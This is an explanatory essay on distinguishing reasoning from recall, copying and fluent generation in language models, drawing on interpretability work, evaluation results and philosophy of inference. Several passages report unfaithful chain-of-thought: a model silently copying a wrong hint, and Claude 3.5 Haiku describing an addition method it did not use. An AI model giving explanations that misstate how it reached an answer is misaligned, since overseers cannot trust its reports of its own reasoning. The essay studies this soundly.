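# How to Tell Whether a Language Model's Answer Comes from Reasoning About the Question or from Fluent Text Generation

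## Two explanations of the same answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer that is often correct and well argued. Two processes could produce the same answer. One is *relevance-driven reasoning*, in which the model works from what the question asks and the facts that bear on it, so that changing those changes the answer accordingly. The other is *fluent generation*, in which the model produces text that is likely in its context, whether or not the details of the question determined the answer.

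There is now little doubt that models can get hard answers right. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Researchers disagree about how it did so. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts the result but suspects "approximate retrieval" from the training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the question matters in practice because people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust the system even when nobody can easily check its output.

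### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, appends it, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

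Only the text carries over from one cycle to the next, apart from a cache of earlier calculations that the model could recompute from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word in each interval. Such a person would write down intermediate results, might do several sums mentally before recording one of them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could read, so an onlooker could easily misunderstand the board.

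*Pretraining* sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what M computes, by searching for the values that give the highest total log-probability to a huge collection of existing text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the formal definition. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces whole responses, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. Early on, developers used rewards based on people's preferences to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. Math and code allow a stricter reward because a program can check the result. DeepSeek used this kind of reward to train R1, introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's models tried different approaches to each problem and received 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Scientific American's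 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that this process did not teach R1 to follow reasoning examples that people had selected.

A *chain of thought*, or trace, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. A *reasoning model* writes a long trace without being asked, usually because it was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. Traces help because each cycle can do only a limited amount of computation, and later cycles can build on the intermediate results written down by earlier ones.

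Levy and colleagues point out that when only the final answer is rewarded, the reasoning trace can take any form that helps produce that answer. The model can also use any process to reach the answer, since a procedure that solves the problem earns the same reward as a trick that happens to give the right number. Varied training problems discourage tricks, because a trick that fails on another problem earns nothing there, but this works only to the extent that the problems vary. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen either kind of process, so knowing that a model was trained with it is weak evidence about how the model produced any one answer.

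### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

Language models generate text by predicting the next token, which does not rule out reasoning, though people often argue that it does. For the text "17 × 23 =", training rewards a high probability on "391". A model can make that prediction by multiplying or by having memorized the line from a web page, and the training objective scores the prediction the same way in both cases.

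Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a related point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They compare two imagined systems, one for baseball questions and one for baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the baseball system is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and useless on whisking an egg. The explanation lies in the relations among tokens that each system has learned. The paper also argues that later training gives a model a new function, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. This is a good argument against calling models "just" next-token predictors, but it doesn't establish that models reason, and the paper leaves aside whether they are sensitive to meaning at all.

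*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues for the opposite conclusion, in more careful terms than the slogan. Højer treats a model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that assigns a probability distribution over next tokens to each context up to some maximum length. Training fits this rule to the statistics of a body of text and does not enforce logic. Ideally, the rule would give logically equivalent contexts nearly the same continuations. When it does, Højer attributes the match to a regularity learned from the data, which is not guaranteed to hold for the next pair of contexts. Højer therefore prefers the statistical term "inference" to "reasoning".

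Højer is right that there is no guarantee. But a kernel is again a description of inputs and outputs, and one can write any deterministic program as a kernel, including a long-division program that gives probability 1 to the correct next digit. Being a kernel therefore does not distinguish calculation from recall. The more useful part of Højer's formalism is a pair of quantities that researchers could measure: how far the output distribution moves when someone rewrites the input without changing its logic, and how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a valid rule. Højer thinks good scores would show only that the kernel is stable, but anyone who defines reasoning by how answers depend on questions will take them as evidence of reasoning. More measurements will not settle this part of the dispute because it is about what "reasoning" means, and philosophers have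 their own accounts of inference.

Experiments can show, at least in individual cases, that a token predictor computes intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas came between the activity for Dallas and the output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas activity and activated the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so both a step-by-step route and a shortcut contributed to the answer. Their tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result shows that intermediate steps occur but doesn't measure how often.

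The same team reported that the model often had candidate rhyme words active before it began a line of verse, so a model that writes one token at a time can still plan more than one token ahead. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for this planning in four much smaller open models and did not find it. Jacopin treats this result as a limit on where the original finding holds rather than a refutation.

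### Three routes to 138

Suppose a prompt contains this problem: "A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, and teachers hand out 30 pencils. How many are left?" The answer is 14 × 12 − 30 = 138. The prompt also contains a stray line, "Another student got 138."

A model could produce 138 in three ways. It might compute the number from the quantities in the problem, recall it if the problem and its solution were in the training data (which researchers call *contamination*), or copy it from the stray line. Recall and copying are *shortcuts*, ways of reaching the right answer that bypass the question's content. Any of the three can come with a neat worked solution, because such answers usually appear with one.

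If the question has 15 boxes instead of 14 and is otherwise unchanged, the correct answer becomes 150, and only the computing process gives it. Recall and copying still produce 138. If the number in the stray line is changed instead, only the copying process gives a different answer.

| Process | Original problem | 15 boxes instead of 14 | 14 boxes, stray line changed to 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 138 | 150 | 138 |
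| Recalling | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| Copying | 138 | 138 | 142 |

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the copying case with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm, so its perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt includes an incorrect hint that the sides sum to 32 cm, a model may write 32 in its last step and its conclusion without ever mentioning the hint.

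The table simplifies how actual models behave. A model could have stored a template for pencil problems (multiply the first two numbers, subtract the last) and fill in whatever numbers appear. It would pass the 15-box edit, but it would fail an edit in which the supplier adds 30 free pencils instead of teachers handing out 30. The answer is now 198, and the template still gives 138. A model that does work from the question may also miscalculate 15 × 12 and fail an edit it would usually pass. A single result on an edited problem therefore changes how likely each explanation is, by an amount one can calculate, but doesn't settle which is right.

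### How far one observation should move the odds

An observation supports one explanation over its rival to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. Here it is the probability of the observation if the model reasoned, divided by its probability if the model used a shortcut. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

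A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the observation looks.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model that reasons gets a certain kind of question right 90% of the time, and a model that uses a shortcut gets it right 60% of the time. One right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, so someone who began at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability that the model reasons. Now suppose that on an edited version of the question, the model that reasons is right 85% of the time and the one that uses a shortcut is right 5% of the time. One right answer to the edited question has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.05 = 17, which moves even odds to 17 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

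| Observation | If reasoning | If shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Wrong on the original | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Passes the edited version | 85% | 5% | 17 | 94% |
| Fails the edited version | 15% | 95% | 0.16 | 14% |

Passing the edited question is much stronger evidence of reasoning than passing the original, even though the reasoner does slightly worse on the edited one. This is almost entirely because the shortcut user seldom passes the edited question.

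The calculation can go wrong because the 5% applies only to a particular shortcut. If the edited version has also leaked into the training data, a model that recalls answers might pass it 85% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1. The stored pencil template would also pass any edit that changes only the numbers. The result depends on the starting odds too. Someone who gave reasoning a 10% chance beforehand should end at about 65% after one pass, rather than 94%.

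Ten right answers, at 1.5 each, would multiply to odds of about 58 to 1 only if each were an independent trial. A leaked answer key makes all ten right together, and then ten are little more evidence than one. The calculation also treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, and the Dallas case shows they need not be.

### Depending, reasoning and reporting

"Did the model really reason?" tends to combine three questions: whether the answer depended on the question asked, whether the model reached the answer by reasoning, and whether the written explanation accurately describes how the model reached it. A piece of evidence can answer one of these without answering the others.

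Dependence is the easiest to establish, because one can edit the question and see whether the answer changes. But an answer can depend on the question without coming from reasoning. The pencil template's output changes with every number in the problem, yet the template still subtracts when the problem requires addition. A relevance-driven answer has to change in the right way with everything that matters to it, including the relations between the numbers.

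*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, regardless of what produced the answer, and *faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches the process that produced it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). For Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They ask that each stated step matter to the conclusion, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must also depend on the stated reasons, and the explanation must omit no critical cause, though it need not list every internal operation. They also list logical soundness but concede that it is not strictly required, since an accurate report of a mistaken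 derivation would be unsound.

A case from Lindsey and colleagues shows that the three questions can have different answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5, and the two combined. The answer depended on the question, and the model calculated it. When the researchers asked how, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is plausible, but it does not describe the calculation they had traced. Their explanation is that the model learned to add by one process and to give explanations by another, from the explanations in its training text. A model could also report faithfully on an answer it had not reasoned to, for example by writing "this problem is a familiar one and the answer is 138".

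A trace may fail to explain a model's answer even when the model needs the trace to reach it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where a formula computes each number from all the earlier ones. A program that writes out the sequence as it goes needs the 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but that list doesn't explain how the program computed 42 because it doesn't include the formula.

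Many researchers nonetheless treat traces as such accounts. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim relied on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. A reader can judge a trace's plausibility by reading it, but its faithfulness depends on a process that nobody observes directly. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

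## What counts as answering for a reason

Anyone who tests whether a model reasoned has to assume some view of what reasoning is. Philosophers hold several views, which call for different evidence, and they have long disagreed about whether behavior alone could ever be enough.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by searching a list. Programmers write down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which the replies make sense. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with that sentence and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, the machine picks a conversation that matches all three lines so far and types its fourth line.

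Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input. The machine has this capacity, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. For example, suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Onlookers who learn this stop crediting Jones with the moves, although the moves are just as good. Block accepts that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, but claims that some processes, such as looking up every reply, don't qualify.

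Block's machine would pass any test that edits the question. If the judge asks about 15 boxes of pencils instead of 14, the list contains that conversation too, with the answer 150. So correct changes in the answer are good evidence of reasoning only if something rules out a complete list of conversations.

No physically possible machine could hold an open-ended conversation by looking up stored replies. Block had already estimated that an hour's test allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but argued that a machine need only be logically possible to refute a definition. Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants the logical point and asks which machines could exist. The number of possible conversations doubles with each added bit of information, so the list of stored conversations grows exponentially with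 the length of the test. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. That would cover only about 670 bits of conversation, roughly 140 English words or less than a minute of speech.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also counts the time that signals need to cross the machine. This lowers the limit on the length of test it could pass to about 27 seconds, even at one bit per Planck volume, which is vastly denser than any real storage. For a machine a mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimeter, the limit is 5.6 seconds. The 2006 paper also bounds the chance that a weak machine passes by luck. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of handling more than three quarters of 1,000 chosen at random.

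This defense fails for narrow tests. If each of the three numbers in the pencil problem can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are a billion possible problems. Storing their answers at four bytes each takes four gigabytes, which fits on a phone. So when a benchmark varies only the numbers, the size of a lookup table is not a reason to rule one out.

Language models are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorize is limited. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), large networks can still encode individual input-output pairs as well as general features, although the pure lookup view is highly implausible for the cases discussed there. Millière and Buckner also describe a more sophisticated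 skeptical view, that models do well on problems close to their training examples and fail on unfamiliar ones. This view doesn't require a giant list, so Shieber's argument doesn't apply to it. Testing it requires questions that differ from the training data in some known way.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the toaster verdict. He considers a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure that works out all its replies in advance and stores them in a table. The table is then an optimized version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with thought should be willing to credit the table too. His argument is more convincing about where the replies came from than about the moment of lookup, when the machine works nothing out. But it shows that stored answers and reasoning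 can be hard to separate, as when someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart uses it while working out the rest of a problem.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the difference by comparing how much a system covers with how much storage it needs. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (m × b), so a longer table scores lower. A table with a reply for every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. McDermott's table would score about as low, even if the program behind it scored well.

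Block's conclusion leaves room for behavioral tests. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends them as evidence about internal processing, which doesn't require defining intelligence by behavior. It concedes that a robot with a lookup table could pass a false-belief task, which tests understanding that another person can be mistaken. A useful test is therefore one that a lookup system would probably fail.

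### Having a reason and using it

Block admits he has no account of the "richness" of processing that the list machine lacks. Philosophers who study inference have tried to specify the right kind of process.

Suppose a student's notebook contains a correct calculation showing that 138 pencils are left, but the student believes the answer only because a friend gave it. The student has a good reason for the belief but doesn't hold it for that reason. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, use a related distinction. A *normative* reason counts in favor of something, and a *motivating* reason guides the person. Health is a normative reason to eat vegetables, but someone may eat them only to please a parent. When a model prints a valid argument above its answer, the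 argument is a normative reason for the answer, but it may not be the reason the model gave that answer.

A question can cause an answer without giving a reason for it. For example, the word "pencils" might call up 138 from a memorized page. Paul Boghossian's *taking condition* excludes such cases. As Gottlieb and colleagues present it, people infer a conclusion from premises only if they take the premises to support it. They don't need a separate thought about their own beliefs, but taking is something a thinker does, which helps explain why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly.

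Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that most inferences need much less than this, and that many are fast and unconscious. They define a *bare inferential transition* from one mental state to another by three conditions:

- Both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts arranged as in a sentence.
- The mind's architecture contains a rule that applies to the states because of that arrangement.
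- No other factor is responsible for the transition.

A typical rule is "F(X); if F(X), then G(X); therefore G(X)". It works as well for chairs as for couches because it ignores the subject matter. A mind would still be making inferences even if its built-in rule were a fallacy, such as concluding F(X) from G(X) and "if F(X), then G(X)".

Cameron Buckner sets a less demanding standard and treats inference as a refined form of association. Lions usually leave giraffes alone, but some have learned that they can safely attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's account, a lion that recognizes this kind of situation and attacks has made an inference.

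| Account | What makes a step an inference | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion | The model gives up the conclusion on learning that the premises don't support it, even if it still accepts them |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in rule applies to the structure of the thoughts | The step works for any subject matter, and the structure of the model's internal states drives it |
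| Buckner | The thinker judges that a case is of a familiar kind | The model treats the same cue differently when the context changes what the cue means |

Of these, the requirement for built-in rules is the hardest to meet. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a built-in rule describes what a mind would do if it made no performance errors, so a mind can have the rule and still make frequent errors. A system can also act in line with a rule it doesn't contain, as Block's machine does with arithmetic. Researchers therefore can't tell from test scores alone whether a model contains a rule, and have to look inside it. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, don't bind variables (attach a value to a placeholder such as X) and have limited ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Most of that research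 predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Stoljar and Zhang's argument that models don't think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that a language model isn't a thinker at all. Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
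3. Therefore, language models do not think.

The argument's form is valid because an assumption that leads to a contradiction must be false. A thinker is rational, in the modest sense used here, if it usually makes correct inferences. An inference is correct if the starting beliefs entail or confirm the resulting belief.

To support premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a thinker whose evidence never supports its conclusions. They say it would be better to suppose that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is such an irrational one. They offer the premise as true by and large, so familiar human biases don't refute it.

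Premise 2 depends on what a model's evidence is about. According to Stoljar and Zhang, if a model has beliefs to reason from, they are about statistical patterns among words. These beliefs wouldn't justify concluding that Paris is in France, because facts about which English words follow which don't support a conclusion about a city. If the conclusion is also only about words, the inference may be correct, but then the model is at best reasoning about tokens.

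The second premise is easier to doubt. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world, and the Texas activity that Lindsey and colleagues found between "Dallas" and "Austin" looks like an example. Training on text also doesn't imply that a model's states are only about text, since people learn much of their geography by reading. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that human readers already know from experience what many words refer to. The disagreement then depends on whether text alone can teach a system what words are about. Evidence that it can would have to show that a model's internal states track facts such as where a city is, and that its answers depend on those states.

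Gottlieb and colleagues argue against premise 1 instead. In Stoljar and Zhang's sense, an irrational system makes incorrect inferences. Incorrect inferences are still inferences. A math teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Since making inferences is a form of thinking, an irrational system thinks. Gottlieb and colleagues check the claim that incorrect inferences are inferences against the accounts of Boghossian, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and Buckner, and find that it holds, or nearly holds, on all of them.

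They have shown that a thinker can be irrational, which doesn't quite refute a generalization about thinkers. Stoljar and Zhang could also say that a system that never draws a supported conclusion makes no inferences at all, rather than only bad ones. Gottlieb and colleagues call such a system *arational*, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it, as they don't apply to a rock.

### Could a model think only by association?

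Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models are arational but may think anyway. They argue that if models think, they probably do so only by association. In association, one thought brings up another, as PARIS brings up FRANCE, but no rule connects them and the first doesn't support the second.

One argument is that associations can be identified by what changes them. People who vomit after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick when they smell it again, even if they learn that poison caused the illness. Experience can change such an association in two ways. In *extinction*, one thing keeps appearing without the other, as when a bell rings many times and no food comes. In *counterconditioning*, the association acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. On this argument, a mental transition is probably associative if only these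 two methods change it directly and rational intervention doesn't, and the transitions in language models meet this condition.

To support this, they go through the ways of changing what a model does:

- **More pretraining.** Imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It follows "sleep" with "furiously" until training on Wikipedia, where the pairing is rare, weakens the link. They count this as extinction.
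- **Fine-tuning on human ratings.** Raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", and the model stops producing them. They count this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing the temperature.** This setting controls how randomly the program picks among likely tokens. It affects everything at once, as electrodes in a brain might, so they don't count it as acting directly on any one transition.
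- **Conversation.** A user can give the model reasons, and it often responds appropriately. They argue that this isn't rational intervention either.

The first two items are weak evidence by themselves. Children who learn long division through repetition and grades still learn division, and training a model with rewards doesn't show that the resulting process is associative. But a teacher can also explain division to children, so the argument depends on whether explaining something to a model counts.

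Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if that person believes it. If models have beliefs, these are plausibly in the weights, or parameters. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs or, therefore, its motivating reason. They argue that this holds whether reasons are mental states, propositions or facts. They also consider the weaker idea that a message might rationally redirect the model's attention. But on Susanna Siegel's account, attention can be assessed as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so applying this idea would require already knowing whether the model makes inferences.

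The claim that beliefs must be in the weights is the weak step. Gottlieb and colleagues define thoughts to include passing judgments as well as standing beliefs, and a passing judgment need not leave a lasting change. People with severe amnesia can change their minds because of something they have just heard, even though they will forget it within minutes. In a model, the conversation text and the internal activity it produces could hold such a judgment while the weights stay fixed.

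Their criterion also seems to support the opposing view. Telling the sick diner about the poison doesn't remove the nausea, but telling a model that the supplier added 30 free pencils, instead of teachers handing out 30, can change its answer from 138 to 198 at once, without repetition or reward. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning.

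They could reply that the message only gives the model a different starting point and doesn't change the transition. An associative system also produces different outputs from different inputs, and a model that copies will change its answer if a stray line says "Another student got 142". This is a fair point, so a changed answer isn't enough. Better evidence would be selective revision, in which the model changes its answer when a remark bears on it and keeps the answer when an equally fluent remark doesn't. For example, the model should change its answer from 138 to 168 if it's told that the teachers returned all 30 pencils, but not if it's told that the pencils were blue. An associative system could pass some of these trials, but it would need a learned link for each kind of remark, so its chance of passing falls as the remarks become more varied and less familiar.

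Gottlieb and colleagues conclude more cautiously that conversation can't settle the matter unless we already assume that models can infer. Selective revision can be evidence without that assumption, as long as it is more probable if the model is responding to reasons than if it is associating.

### Højer's definition by invariance

Højer leaves beliefs out of the matter and works with the model's output probabilities. Let x be a prompt, and let κ(· | x) be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible continuation. Let T be a set of edits that preserve the logic of a prompt, such as replacing "school" with "library" in the pencil problem. The model is approximately *transformation-invariant* if, for every edit t in T,

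V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T

V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the model gives 138 a probability of 0.9 on the original problem and 0.7 on the library version, with the rest on 140 both times. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, so the error term ε_T is at least 0.2.

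The other definition concerns rules. Let r be a rule such as modus ponens, which goes from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". The model is *inferentially invariant* for r if, whenever y follows from x by r,

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r

and this still holds after edits that preserve the logic. If the lowest probability that the model gives to any valid conclusion is 0.97, then δ_r is 0.03.

A model needs to keep both ε_T and δ_r low. One that always answers 138 has an ε_T of 0, because no rewording changes its answer, but it gives the wrong conclusion when the numbers change. The definitions are strict because each error term is the worst case rather than an average, which could hide a few bad failures. A valid conclusion can have several wordings, and if the model splits its probability between "the ground is wet" and "the ground is damp", δ_r rises even though the logic is fine. The measure therefore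 works best for short, fixed answers. Højer proposes testing the definitions on small transformers trained on artificial text with a known logical structure. Other researchers have measured related effects in large models, mostly as drops in accuracy on edited questions.

Højer avoids the word "reasoning" because a model is not guaranteed to follow logic, and for two other reasons. Standard definitions describe thinking about something logically and systematically, but language researchers tend to use the word for text written out in steps, without examining what produced it. The word also has psychological connotations, which "inference" lacks in its statistical sense of generalizing from sample data.

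Requiring guaranteed logic would exclude people as well. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational choice shouldn't depend on the wording of the options, and their experiments famously show that people's choices do. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, a mind can have a rule and often break it. The word "inference" isn't a neutral replacement either, because philosophers use it for the thing in dispute. Gottlieb and colleagues say their question includes whether text generation is really inference.

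### Success as evidence

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) takes the opposite view, that success at open-ended inference is itself good evidence of reasoning. Rothschild uses "reason" in a mechanical sense. On this definition, a system reasons if it regularly produces reasonable inferences across a wide range of the subjects that people think about, such as causes, other agents and numbers, and does more than repeat memorized text. It doesn't need intentions or any particular kind of mental state.

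To show that this is more than skill with language, Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" that writes grammatical sentences roughly on the topic. Asked why US states have different birds as mascots, it says that birds build nests in many states. The sentence is grammatical, but the reply breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relation, that speakers should be relevant. Actual models do far better. In August 2024 Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. It answered that the roll would move toward the lower side, at a speed that depended on the tilt and the friction, and might fall off the edge.

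Rothschild argues that memorization can't explain this kind of performance in general, because there isn't enough training text to cover what people ask. Even a model that only repeated passages would have to choose the right one, which is a hard inference problem. This resembles Shieber's argument about storage, and it is strong evidence that the models are neither lookup tables nor fluent idiots. The case has since become stronger. Rothschild listed careful mathematical reasoning among the models' weaknesses in 2025, but a general-purpose model has now solved the unit distance problem.

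Success is weaker evidence against Millière and Buckner's skeptic, who expects models to do well on anything close enough to familiar text. ChatGPT's answer about the toilet paper left out the case where the roll is standing on its end and would probably stay put. The answer would look much the same whether the model had worked through the situation or had blended common descriptions of round objects on slopes. Asking again with the roll on its end would help show which it had done.

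Gottlieb and colleagues have a different objection to arguments from ability. Seeing involves inference, because the visual system has to work out what is there from incomplete information. But we don't usually say that the person makes these inferences, since only a part of them does. Similarly, a model could have an ability that requires inference without the model itself inferring anything. Rothschild can accept this, because the mechanical sense of "reason" leaves open who or what does the reasoning. Arguments from ability are also limited because success across thousands of questions is evidence about a model in general, and a model that reasons about most of them may still have recalled or copied its answer to any particular one.

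## What a correct answer shows

A correct answer is good evidence of reasoning when the model was unlikely to reach it any other way. A model might answer a familiar exam question correctly more than half the time without reasoning about it, but it would almost never produce a long, correct proof of something nobody had proved before without reasoning.

### Guesses and leaked questions

A blind guess at a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so one right answer can multiply the odds that a model reasoned rather than guessed by at most 4. The factor is smaller if the model can spot the right option without reading the question. Ten right answers to independent questions could multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million, so guessing is the easiest rival explanation to rule out. Test writers can also make a lucky guess less likely by using questions with many possible answers. In the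 puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver fills in a grid of colored cells, and even a 3 × 3 grid with ten colors can be filled in a billion ways.

Contamination is harder to exclude, and the usual remedy is to write new questions. ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside", has been public since 2023, so any recent model may have been trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that builds new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to apply to them. They made 1,600 puzzles, reviewed them all by hand, and tested eight open-weight models on them. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest at 63.5%, while Gemma-4-31B scored 58.0% and the older, smaller Qwen3-8B scored 4.0%.

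The better models evidently do more than recall published puzzles, but they may have been trained on similar ones, since several programs that generate large numbers of ARC-like puzzles already existed.

These scores don't reveal how much contamination had inflated scores on the old puzzles. Measuring that takes a controlled comparison, in which the same model sits the old test and a new one that people find equally hard. The result needs careful reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one. If it recalls the answers to a share *c* of the old questions and solves the rest at its usual 80%, then

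0.90 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.80

and *c* is 0.5. A drop of only ten points is compatible with the model having memorized half the test, because it could have solved most of those questions anyway. A small gap therefore suggests that the model is able, but it is poor evidence that the test hadn't leaked.

Even a problem listed as unsolved can have a solution in the training data. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, a number theory question that had been open for nearly 30 years, and wrote the proof in a language that a computer can check. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was impressed that it did this without human help. But he also thought the solution was fairly easy and short, and possibly already in the training data, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025). The computer check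 showed that the proof was correct, but not that it was new.

### Rules that happen to fit

A model can also reason about the question and still be right for a poor reason. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the original ConceptARC puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

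In one puzzle the answer is the color in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each color, so "second smallest" has no meaning for colors. The rule still fit every example and gave the right answer. In another puzzle, where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by color number and removed the first two. That rule also fit the examples but gave the wrong grid. Scoring only accuracy would mark Claude right and Gemini wrong, although they made much the same kind of mistake.

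The researchers tried the puzzles both as text and as images. These are the results with medium reasoning effort and access to the programming language Python:

| Model | Right grids (text) | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids (images) | Intended rule stated (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
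| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

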